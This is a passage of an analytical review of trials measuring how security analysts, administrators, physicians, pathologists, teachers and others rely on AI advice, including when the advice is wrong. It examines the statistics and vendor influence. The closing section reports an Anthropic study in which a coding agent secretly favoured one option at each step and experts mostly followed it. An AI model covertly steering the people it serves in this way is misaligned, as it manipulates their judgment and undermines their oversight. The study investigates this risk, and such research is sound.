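When an AI sorts cases well, few of the cases it clears contain targets, so the prevalence effect can add to the effect of its verdicts. Dutch screening detects cancer in 0.72% of the women it examines. In both of Gommers's experiments, half the mammograms came from women with cancer, and participants in the first knew that the share was higher than usual. They had more reason to keep searching a low-risk image than they would at work, where AI might reduce their searching more than it did in the experiments.

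The rarity of attacks also makes the reading times in Bono's trial harder to interpret. Aware analysts who read the last 20 emails quickly may have trusted the verdicts, stopped expecting attacks or had more practice by then. Comparing their times with the Blind group's on the same emails would separate the first explanation from the other two.

### Telling reallocation from neglect

Moving time between cases is useful if analysts take it from cases where more reading would change nothing and spend it on cases where more reading would correct an error. Comparing the time spent on malicious and harmless emails can't show whether they did this, because the malicious group includes both the attacks that the agent flagged and the one it missed. The time spent on the missed attack would show whether analysts neglected it.

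Bono does not publish that time, but his averages allow a rough estimate. If Aware analysts spent between 3.1 and 3.3 minutes on each of the four flagged attacks, they spent between 0.8 and 1.6 minutes on the fifth. In the slow-start example, an attack late in the queue takes 1.6 minutes even if verdicts have no effect. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no neglect to analysts spending half as long on the missed attack as they otherwise would have. Rounding in the published times widens this range slightly.

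A future trial could measure neglect more directly by logging whether analysts check the evidence that exposes each seeded error. If the link in a fake DocuSign notice shows that it is fake, the log should record whether the analyst checked where the link leads. There are then four possible results, depending on whether the analyst checked the link and whether they caught the error.

| | Analyst rejects the wrong verdict | Analyst accepts the wrong verdict |
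|---|---|---|
| Opened the decisive evidence | Checked the verdict | Misread the evidence or deferred to the agent |
| Did not open it | Noticed something else or guessed | May have neglected the email |

The trial should compare these results with those of a group like Bono's Blind group. If verdicts mainly increase the number of analysts who never open the decisive evidence, they are drawing attention away from it. If they mainly increase the number who open it and still accept the wrong verdict, analysts are seeing the evidence but giving it less weight. Making analysts open more files might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

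Extra time spent on flagged emails is weaker evidence of checking, partly because analysts with an agent have more to read. For example, the agent's explanation of the fake DocuSign email is about 80 words and takes around 20 seconds to read, roughly a third of the extra time that Aware analysts spent on each malicious email.

Analysts may also spend the time rechecking evidence the agent has already used. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, even though both came partly from the same X-ray. A phishing analyst who reads that a link looks suspicious, opens it and agrees could make the same mistake by counting their agreement as a second reason to call the email malicious. Researchers could learn more about independent checking from a log that recorded how often analysts open evidence the agent's explanation does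 not mention, and whether they do so before or after reading the explanation.

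## Do trials of other security and IT assistants find similar gains?

Other trials mostly found similar gains. In four other trials by Microsoft and one by an industry association, people with an AI assistant scored higher and worked faster overall, but the gains varied widely and some tasks took longer with AI. None of the five trials reports what people did when the AI was wrong. The best evidence on that comes from a trial outside security, in which law students checked debt cases.

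### Managing sign-in rules

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a trial of another Microsoft agent, run at about the same time as Bono's phishing trial. The agent makes suggestions to administrators who manage conditional access policies, the rules that determine who can sign in to a company's systems and under what conditions. The researchers recruited 162 administrators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and randomly assigned 79 to receive the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without them. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools, so the trial measures what the agent added to those.

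The administrators did four tasks in a simulated company, each worth up to one point.

| Task | Without agent | With agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two overlapping policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find which recommended policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the gradual rollout of a new policy | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The total score rose by 48%, from 45% of the available points to 67%. The largest improvement was in finding missing policies, where the F1 score tripled to 0.46, which is still poor. An administrator with that score and equal precision and recall would overlook more than half of the missing policies, and more than half of the policies they reported as missing would already be in place.

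Bono and colleagues don't report how well the agent scored alone, so the published results don't show whether the administrators followed poor suggestions or ignored good ones. The paper lists "potential overreliance on the agent" among the things the study did not measure.

### Comparing times at equal accuracy

Administrators with the agent took 40.4 minutes on average, 35% less than the control group's 61.9 minutes. Bono and colleagues report a 43% saving because they estimate how long the control group would have needed to score as well as the agent group.

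They first fit a straight line to the control group's results,

time = α + β × score,

where β is the number of extra minutes that go with each extra point. They then read off the time on this line at the other group's average score of 2.66, and compare it with the 40.4 minutes that group took. A saving of 43% implies a predicted time of about 71 minutes, so each extra point went with roughly 10 more minutes of work.

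The adjustment is needed because an administrator who abandons a 30-minute task after five minutes lowers the control group's average time, which makes the agent seem less useful than it was. The pay scheme rewarded both speed and accuracy, which gave people a reason to give up early. Control administrators spent only 4.5 minutes looking for missing policies, the task on which they scored worst, and 16.4 minutes on the rollout plan.

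For merging policies and adding users, Bono and colleagues compared the times of only the people who answered correctly. If the total times are the sums of the four tasks, control administrators spent an average of 41 minutes on these two tasks, while correct answers took 49. The people who failed were therefore faster, which also suggests that some of the control group gave up. With the agent, the average was 26 minutes and correct answers took 22, so the people who failed were slower.

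Both adjustments weaken the protection of random assignment. With the agent, 76% of administrators added users successfully, compared with 49% without it, so those who succeeded without it were probably more able than those who succeeded with it. The straight line has a similar problem because it compares different people. Experts tend to be quick and accurate, which flattens the line and may understate how much longer a typical administrator would need to improve. The 43% is therefore less certain than the 35%, although both favour the agent.

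### Microsoft's earlier trials

Microsoft developed this method in trials of Copilot for Security, a chat assistant that summarises incidents and explains attackers' code. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 novices and then 147 security professionals on simulated attacks. On multiple-choice questions worth 15 points, Copilot raised the novices' average from 7.15 to 9.67 (35%) and the professionals' from 9.07 to 9.74 (7%). At equal accuracy, it saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%.

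Without the adjustment, novices in the control group finished only about five minutes later than those with Copilot. Edelman and colleagues believe many in the control group gave up and guessed or left questions blank. The novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, which is a good reason not to measure time savings by asking users.

Novices with Copilot also outscored professionals without it. Copilot may have made up for the novices' lack of training, but the tasks may also have suited Copilot. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were "closely linked to Copilot's capabilities" and that real work would match those capabilities less closely.

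Professionals took 26% longer with Copilot when choosing how to respond to an attack, probably because it often needed more than 20 seconds to open and the task was short. They also wrote incident summaries, which a language model checked for 15 key facts. Summaries written with Copilot contained 6.95 of these facts on average, compared with 4.67 without it. But people could paste in Copilot's own summary, and an invented detail would not have lowered the score because the grader did not check for unsupported claims.

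*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) tested a version of Copilot for people who manage staff accounts and devices. Among 181 participants, those with Copilot scored 35% higher and, for the same accuracy, took 30% less time. The gains were largest when participants had to write an answer from several sources. On multiple-choice questions, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant and people with Copilot took 25% longer.

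The multiple-choice questions also showed a weakness in the method. Control participants who spent longer on them tended to score worse, presumably because people who knew the answer responded at once. The fitted line therefore slopes downwards, as if the control group could have become more accurate by spending less time.

### Two alerts and a Dropzone agent

The largest time savings come from *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of Dropzone AI's agent by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing. According to its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to investigate alerts with the agent or manually. Everyone handled the same two alerts, one about access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and one about failed logins to a Microsoft system. The manual group used standard tools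 from Amazon and Microsoft.

The Alliance counted a conclusion as correct if the participant correctly identified whether the alert needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives these results:

| Alert | Correct with agent | Correct without agent | Time saved with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 45% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 61% |

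Other accounts give different figures. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts the manual group's accuracy at 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points. The Alliance's press release reports a 22% gain on the first alert (storage) and 29% on the second (logins), but the percentages in its blog post give gains of 29 points on the first and 22 on the second. Using the blog's figures and assuming groups of 74, the 95% confidence intervals are about 18 to 40 points for the storage alert and 8 to 36 for the login alert. The agent's users were clearly more accurate on these two alerts, but two alerts are a very small sample of a security team's work.

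The Alliance also scored how many of seven expected steps each investigation covered. This score fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group and by 16% in the group with the agent. The Alliance attributes the difference to fatigue, but two alerts seem too few to tire the analysts, and the second may have been harder to investigate by hand.

Neither the press release nor the blog post mentions any case in which the agent was wrong. According to the report, as quoted by Virtualization Review, the study focused on alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If both alerts needed action, someone who called for action every time would have scored 100% without investigating either one.

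Participants' confidence is a poor guide to how carefully they checked. People working without the agent were as confident as people with it, even though they reached the wrong conclusion about a third of the time, so they evidently had little sense of when they were wrong. Virtualization Review nonetheless treats the similar confidence of the two groups as evidence against over-reliance.

### When the AI is always right

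A trial in which the agent never gives wrong advice cannot reveal over-reliance, because participants have no wrong advice to follow. It can still detect under-reliance, because participants who have the agent and answer wrongly must have rejected good advice.

If the agent was right about the storage alert, analysts' accuracy would be 97% whether they checked its verdict or copied it. But if the agent is wrong on one alert in ten in daily work, and those alerts are no harder for people than the rest, checking makes a difference. Analysts who check as well as the manual group did would get 68% of those alerts right, for an overall accuracy of 94%. Analysts who copy the agent as readily as before would get 3% of them right, for an overall accuracy of 88%.

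Copying the agent's verdicts would still score well above the manual group's 68%. On these assumptions, copying would lose its advantage only if the agent were wrong on more than about 31% of alerts.

### Law students checking debt cases

A trial led by Stanford researchers did include AI mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in which a company that has bought someone's debt sues for payment and the person doesn't respond. The court can then rule for the company by default, but only if the company's paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check this.

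The researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and assigned them at random to work with or without an AI assistant. The students had up to ten minutes per case to judge seven requirements, such as whether the company had sued within the four-year limit. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", quoted the relevant passage and linked to its page in the case file.

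Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. They saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, where the quotation let them verify the assistant's answer quickly.

The assistant alone was about 93% accurate, so it gave roughly 100 wrong recommendations among the 1,428 judgments in the comparison. Students with the assistant caught most of these mistakes, but students without it tended to get more of the same judgments right, so the wrong recommendations misled some people. Worledge and colleagues found that this loss was smaller than the gain from correct recommendations. Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

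For one requirement, that the company not ask for more money than in its original complaint, students were right 91% of the time with the assistant and 90% without it. They caught 17 of the 18 faulty cases with the assistant, compared with 11 without it, but more false alarms on sound cases mostly cancelled out that gain in accuracy. When checking the debtor's address, students caught one fewer of the 19 faults with the assistant than without it. A court worried mainly about wrongful judgments would care more about how many faults students caught than about overall accuracy.

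The evidence is also weaker than you would expect from a trial with 66 participants. The paper describes each student reviewing 12 cases, which would give 396 reviews per group, but the comparison uses 204 and the paper does not explain why. The statistical tests treat cases rather than students as the unit of analysis, so the published p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

AI help with legal documents doesn't always make people faster or improve their work. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students. Highlighting important passages in legal complaints cut the students' working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

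### Intelligence and financial analysts

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), German soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions, summarised articles and labelled names and places, while 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers scored the soldiers' answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average.

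The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and the difference was clear on short factual questions. On questions that required an argument or had no clear answer, the difference was not statistically significant. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helps less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous, but with groups this small, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. Many soldiers also ran out of time before the later questions, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

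The test included two trick questions. One was which other nations had taken part in an American air strike, when none had. The AI search answered both wrongly, apparently because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers repeated these wrong answers, which would have been a small but direct test of over-reliance.

The evidence from financial regulation is weaker still. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which 14 analysts at securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Analysts who received AI evidence reports caught 28 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43% faster. The paper also states that 92.9% of the analysts with the reports found them useful. That is 13 out of 14, and no smaller group could give that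 percentage, so either all 14 analysts used the reports at some stage or the figure is wrong.

### The trials side by side

| Trial | Participants | Task | Did the AI err? | Gain in accuracy | Time saved | Reliance tested? | Who ran or supported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 security analysts | Sort reported emails | Yes, through seeded errors | F1 up 48–77% with automatic closing | 11% on the whole queue, not significant | Yes | Microsoft |
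| Bono and colleagues | 162 identity administrators | Manage sign-in rules | Not reported | 48% | 43% at equal accuracy | No | Microsoft |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 security staff | Investigate two alerts | No errors mentioned | 29 and 22 points | 45% and 61% | No test mentioned | The Alliance, with support from Dropzone AI |
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 149 novices | Investigate attacks | Not reported | 35% | 26% at equal accuracy | No | Microsoft |
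| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 147 security professionals | Investigate attacks | Not reported | 7% | 23% at equal accuracy | No | Microsoft |
| Bono and Xu | 181 IT administrators | Manage accounts and devices | Not reported | 35% | 30% at equal accuracy | No | Microsoft |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | Check debt cases | Yes, naturally | 5 points | 26% | Yes | University researchers |
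| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers | Answer intelligence questions | Yes, on two trick questions | Higher overall, unclear on complex questions | Not measured separately | No | A German military university and an AI company |

Percentages in the accuracy column are relative to the control group's score, so they look larger than the same gains in percentage points. The professionals' 7% gain, for example, is less than five points on a 100-point scale.

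### Does it matter that vendors ran most of these trials?

Microsoft employees ran five of the eight trials in the table, and all five tested Microsoft products. Ndichu and colleagues classify the Copilot for Security trial as vendor or preprint evidence and separate it from peer-reviewed studies with working analysts. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported its study, although the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

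Random assignment prevents a vendor from giving its product to the better analysts, but the vendor still chooses the tasks, the scoring and the results to advertise. The choice of tasks may matter most, because if each task matches a feature of the product, the trial can measure those features accurately and still overstate how much the product helps in a normal week.

Researchers' choices after the data arrive can also affect the results. After circulating a first draft, Edelman and colleagues changed both their rules for excluding participants and the questions for the language model that graded the summaries. They report that the conclusions stayed the same. Bono and Xu point out that the gain on multiple-choice questions becomes statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold when the 16 people who got every question wrong are excluded. As in the phishing trial, this exclusion depends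 on one of the outcomes the trial measured.

The research papers are much more balanced than the advertising. Edelman and colleagues report the task on which Copilot slowed professionals down. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, a two-page summary of the same trial, omits that task and calls the results "astounding". Dropzone AI promises "No vendor spin" on its *Beyond the Hype* page and claims that 94% of "skeptical" analysts became advocates of AI. According to the Alliance, participants had rated AI in security at 8.3 out of 10 beforehand, and the 94% is the share of the agent's users who viewed AI more positively afterwards.

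Published methods also let outsiders find problems that they could not find in a press release. In the paper on sign-in rules, for instance, the main text says that safety and the administrator's reasoning account for a quarter of the marks for a rollout plan. But the appendix reproduces the instructions for the language model that graded the plans, and those two categories have no marks of their own there. The discrepancy affects only one of the four tasks.

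University researchers have interests too. Worledge and colleagues built the assistant they tested, and one of the four researchers behind the military trial works for the AI company Aleph Alpha. Among these trials, only the Stanford researchers published the assistant's accuracy and compared what people did when it was right and when it was wrong. Microsoft could probably do the same for the trial on sign-in rules without recruiting more participants, by sorting the administrators' answers by whether the agent's suggestion was correct.

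## What do people do when the AI's advice is wrong?

People often follow wrong advice, even when they would have been right alone. In experiments outside security, the reported harm ranges from 0.2% of pathologists' readings to a loss of two thirds of the right answers in a film quiz. Much of that range comes from how often the AI was wrong, which cases it got wrong and what the researchers used as a comparison, so the figures are a poor measure of how easily each group was misled.

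### Physicians with altered ChatGPT advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

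Three doctors graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in half their cases. For the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps widened to 14.0 points overall (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the top diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6).

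These averages understate the effect of one wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it averaged about 62% on the altered ones, on either measure. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their reasoning scores on the altered cases fell by about 33 points, compared with 23 for the whole group.

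However, the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had it. Suppose physicians working alone would have averaged 75% on the altered cases. Wrong advice would then have lowered the second group's average by 13 points, and the other 10 points of the difference between the groups would come from help that only the first group got. Measuring the two effects separately requires a third group with no AI. The team's follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also lacked such a group, because it tested a warning on 72 physicians who all had ChatGPT. The first trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

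An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, has a similar limit, since it compares wrong advice only with correct advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

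### Pathologists with an AI that rarely errs

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's diagnoses with and without AI. (This is Zhengrui Guo, not the Guo who developed the decision-theory benchmark.) Eight pathologists at a Chinese hospital diagnosed 658 cases twice, with a four-week break between rounds. Half of them saw the AI's diagnosis on the screen only in the first round, and the other half only in the second. The AI's errors were its own mistakes, not ones inserted for the study.

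| | Readings | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 5,144 | 84.5% | 93.3% |
| AI wrong | 120 | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| All | 5,264 | 83.2% | 91.7% |

(The first two rows come from the published counts.)

When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%). Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the error, but the AI's influence was much smaller than that figure suggests, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Three of the four tasks had only two possible diagnoses, so any pathologist who was wrong without the AI gave the same wrong answer as the AI. On those three tasks, pathologists gave the AI's wrong answer in 61% of readings without seeing it and 70% when they saw it.

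In the remaining 12 readings, a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the AI's error. These were only 0.2% of all readings, but they were 35% of the 34 readings in which the AI's error could have turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one. In the other 86 readings where the AI erred, the pathologists were wrong anyway. The 35% is close to the estimate, based on Bono's results, that the seeded misses misled one third of phishing analysts.

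The 35% is a rough figure because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each read by eight people. People also sometimes give different answers when they read a hard case twice, and in four readings a pathologist corrected an earlier mistake despite the AI's wrong answer.

### How much the error rate explains

The share of all cases that wrong advice spoils is a product of three quantities:

share spoiled = e × c × s

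where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that people would have got right alone, and s is the share of those right answers that they give up. For the pathologists, this is 0.023 × 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.2%.

If the AI had been wrong on half the cases, as it was for Qazi's second group, and c and s were unchanged, the share spoiled would rise about 22-fold, to 5%. If the AI had also made its errors on ordinary cases, which the pathologists got right 83% of the time, the share would be about 15%. People who give up right answers equally readily can therefore produce a headline figure of 0.2% or 15%.

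Before adjustment, Qazi's second group chose the right top diagnosis 14 percentage points less often than the first. So the error rate and the choice of cases are enough to explain the whole gap between the two trials, with the error rate the larger factor. The close match is partly luck, since the physicians' loss includes the effect of good advice they missed. The calculation also assumes that people would trust an AI that is wrong half the time as much as one that is nearly always right. That may hold over six cases but is unlikely to hold for months.

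A low harm rate is still a good reason to use an accurate AI. In 10,000 readings like those in the pathology trial, AI errors would make about 23 correct readings wrong, while correct AI advice would lead to about 900 wrong readings being corrected.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

In the pathology trial, the wrong advice always came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether it matters who people think gave the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had received 5 out of 10, with a checklist marking each of the five answers correct or incorrect. The checklist made it easy to work out the fair grade, which was 8 in the version where the 5 was too harsh and 2 in the version where it was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system, and each teacher then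 gave a new grade.

When the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as the AI's. The published headline result, that this gap was 22% larger with the AI label, uses an adjusted difference of 0.30 points (0.10 to 0.50). The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the 5 was too lenient, the adjusted difference was −0.11 points (−0.63 to 0.41), and that interval is too wide to rule out an effect in either direction as large as the one for harsh grades.

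A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, teachers removed only about half the error when the grade was too harsh and less than half when it was too lenient, regardless of who had supposedly given it. This looks like strong deference to any existing grade, and the AI label added a little to it. But no group graded the exercise without seeing a 5 first. Some teachers might have given partial credit for a wrong answer anyway, so we don't know how much harm the wrong grade itself did.

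Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh grades mainly to the teachers' higher opinion of the AI's competence. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly reflect the grades they had chosen.

### Losing "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants recruited online. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could leave any unanswered. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

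In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%. The three larger experiments also scored whether the answers were right. When no money was at stake, the average results per 100 questions were roughly as follows:

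| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 9 |
| "I don't know" | 28 | 1 |
| Wrong | 44 | 90 |

The AI group gave about 46 more wrong answers per 100 questions. About 27 of these replaced "I don't know", and the other 19 replaced right answers. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

These three experiments also tested incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure.

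| Experiment | Declined without AI: no money, money | Declined with AI: no money, money | Right with AI: no money, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: AI on request | 17%, 21% | 1%, 2% | 10%, 17% |
| Fourth: AI on request, payment reminders | 32%, 41% | 2%, 8% | 11%, 16% |
| Fifth: AI shown automatically, payment reminders | 35%, 39% | 1%, 7% | 7%, 14% |

Financial incentives made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. When the advice was optional, people also asked for it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment). But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it, and lost more money as a result. Under the payment rule, the average participant in the fourth experiment lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect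 of incentives on how often people declined, but found no sign of this.

The researchers argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the results because the AI was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films could reasonably accept an answer about a uniform, and newer models did get several of these questions right. The experiments show that having an answer available nearly eliminates "I don't know" responses, but they don't show that people were careless. The researchers also didn't test whether these responses fall as sharply when the AI is usually right, in which case people would often be better off answering.

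### Two answers instead of one

An AI could show more than one answer when its confidence is low. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving people recruited online GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 test questions, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model's preferred answer was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213). The second gain could easily be due to chance. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +14 points, so the advice may have lowered accuracy slightly or raised it considerably on those questions.

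Xu and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign of over-reliance, but some contrast would appear even among careful people. Everyone sees the right answer when the model's first suggestion is right, but otherwise they see it only if it is the second suggestion. The gap between the two gains may also be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear about 11% of the time if the true gains were equal. The researchers' reading of individual responses is better evidence of over-reliance. They found that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

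### What each experiment compared

| Experiment | Participants | How often the AI was wrong | Compared with | Result in comparison | Result with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | Mostly right AI advice | 85% | About 62% on altered cases (estimated) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 mammograms | Right AI advice | 80–82% | 20–46% |
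| Guo and colleagues | 8 pathologists | 2.3% of readings | No AI | 28% | 22% |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Always | The same wrong grade from a colleague | 1.4 points off (harsh grade) | 1.6 points off |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 online participants | Nearly always | No AI | 28% | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Online participants | 62% of the test questions | No AI | Not given separately | 5 points higher, not significant |

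Of the studies above, only the last two experiments and the pathology trial can show whether people did worse with the AI than they would have done alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another such experiment, a simulated diagnostic study in which the accuracy of 223 health professionals fell significantly below baseline when the AI was wrong.

### What made the harm larger or smaller

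Experience only partly protected Dratsch's radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups rated between 80% and 82% of mammograms correctly, so an experiment in which the AI made no errors would not have shown the difference between them. In the pathology trial, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points from the AI and senior ones 4.4, but the paper doesn't report which of them adopted its errors.

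Even teachers who rated their technological skills highly showed the extra deference to harsh AI grades. The effect was also statistically significant among teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees, but not among teachers who rated their skills lower, those 51 or older, or those without postgraduate degrees. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so it is too early to conclude that confident users of technology check the AI's advice less.

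People's confidence was a poor warning of errors. With AI help, it rose both in the film quiz, where people became less accurate, and in the pathology trial, where they became more accurate (from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10). The pathology AI's confidence was a better warning, since all 15 of its errors were among the 242 cases where it was least confident. The pathologists never saw its confidence scores, so the trial can't show whether they would have used them well.

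Of the pathology AI's 15 errors, 13 were on the third of cases that the pathologists found hardest, and none were on the easiest third. We therefore don't know whether these pathologists would have accepted a wrong diagnosis on an easy case, which would have been the clearest sign that they were accepting the AI's diagnoses without checking them.

The evidence on whether ease of checking matters is thinner, because none of these experiments randomised it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled people particularly on tedious tasks, where they used the suggestion as a shortcut. Suggestions tended to help when they narrowed a long text to one claim people could check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. But many of the teachers stayed close to the AI's wrong grade even though they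 had a checklist that practically gave them the right one.

### What applies to security analysts

The medical results are the most relevant because the participants were professionals doing a version of their own job. They make it plausible that, when the agent is wrong, an analyst who would have been right alone gives up the correct answer perhaps a third of the time. If an agent errs on 5% of alerts and analysts alone would get half of those right, they would misjudge about eight alerts in 1,000 that they would have got right without the agent. A security team would have to measure all three rates for itself, since its agent's errors may be easier or harder to spot than the pathology AI's.

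The size of the effect in the film quiz should not carry over to analysts. The participants were lay people who had little to lose, knew nothing about the AI's accuracy and answered questions chosen to make the AI fail. The physicians' cases were also artificial, because everything they needed to know about a patient was in a short text, whereas an analyst can look up a domain or ask the employee who reported the email.

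The teachers deferred more to strict AI grades, but this does not seem to be a general rule either. In phishing, the strict verdict is "malicious", yet Bono's analysts deferred more clearly to wrong verdicts of "not malicious".

Even a much smaller drop in "I don't know" answers could matter in a SOC. A first-tier analyst who is unsure can pass an alert to the second tier, where someone with more time may catch the agent's mistake. If a confident verdict makes analysts less willing to do that, fewer of the agent's errors will reach the second tier. Bono's trial could not detect this because its analysts had to choose between "malicious" and "not malicious". A future trial could let analysts pass emails on, and compare how often those with and without the agent do so when the agent is wrong.

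## Do experts defer to an AI agent when there is no single right answer?

In a trial at Anthropic, experts usually deferred to the agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two reasonable options at each step, and the analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. The trial tests the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions. It doesn't test whether analysts catch an agent's errors, because both options were reasonable.

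### A farm programme and four choices

The participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, all of them knew Python or R and had passed a causal inference test. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

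Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had joined its voluntary advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then submitted an estimate of the benefit and a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they had to make during the analysis and the options for each.

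| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted comparison of levels |
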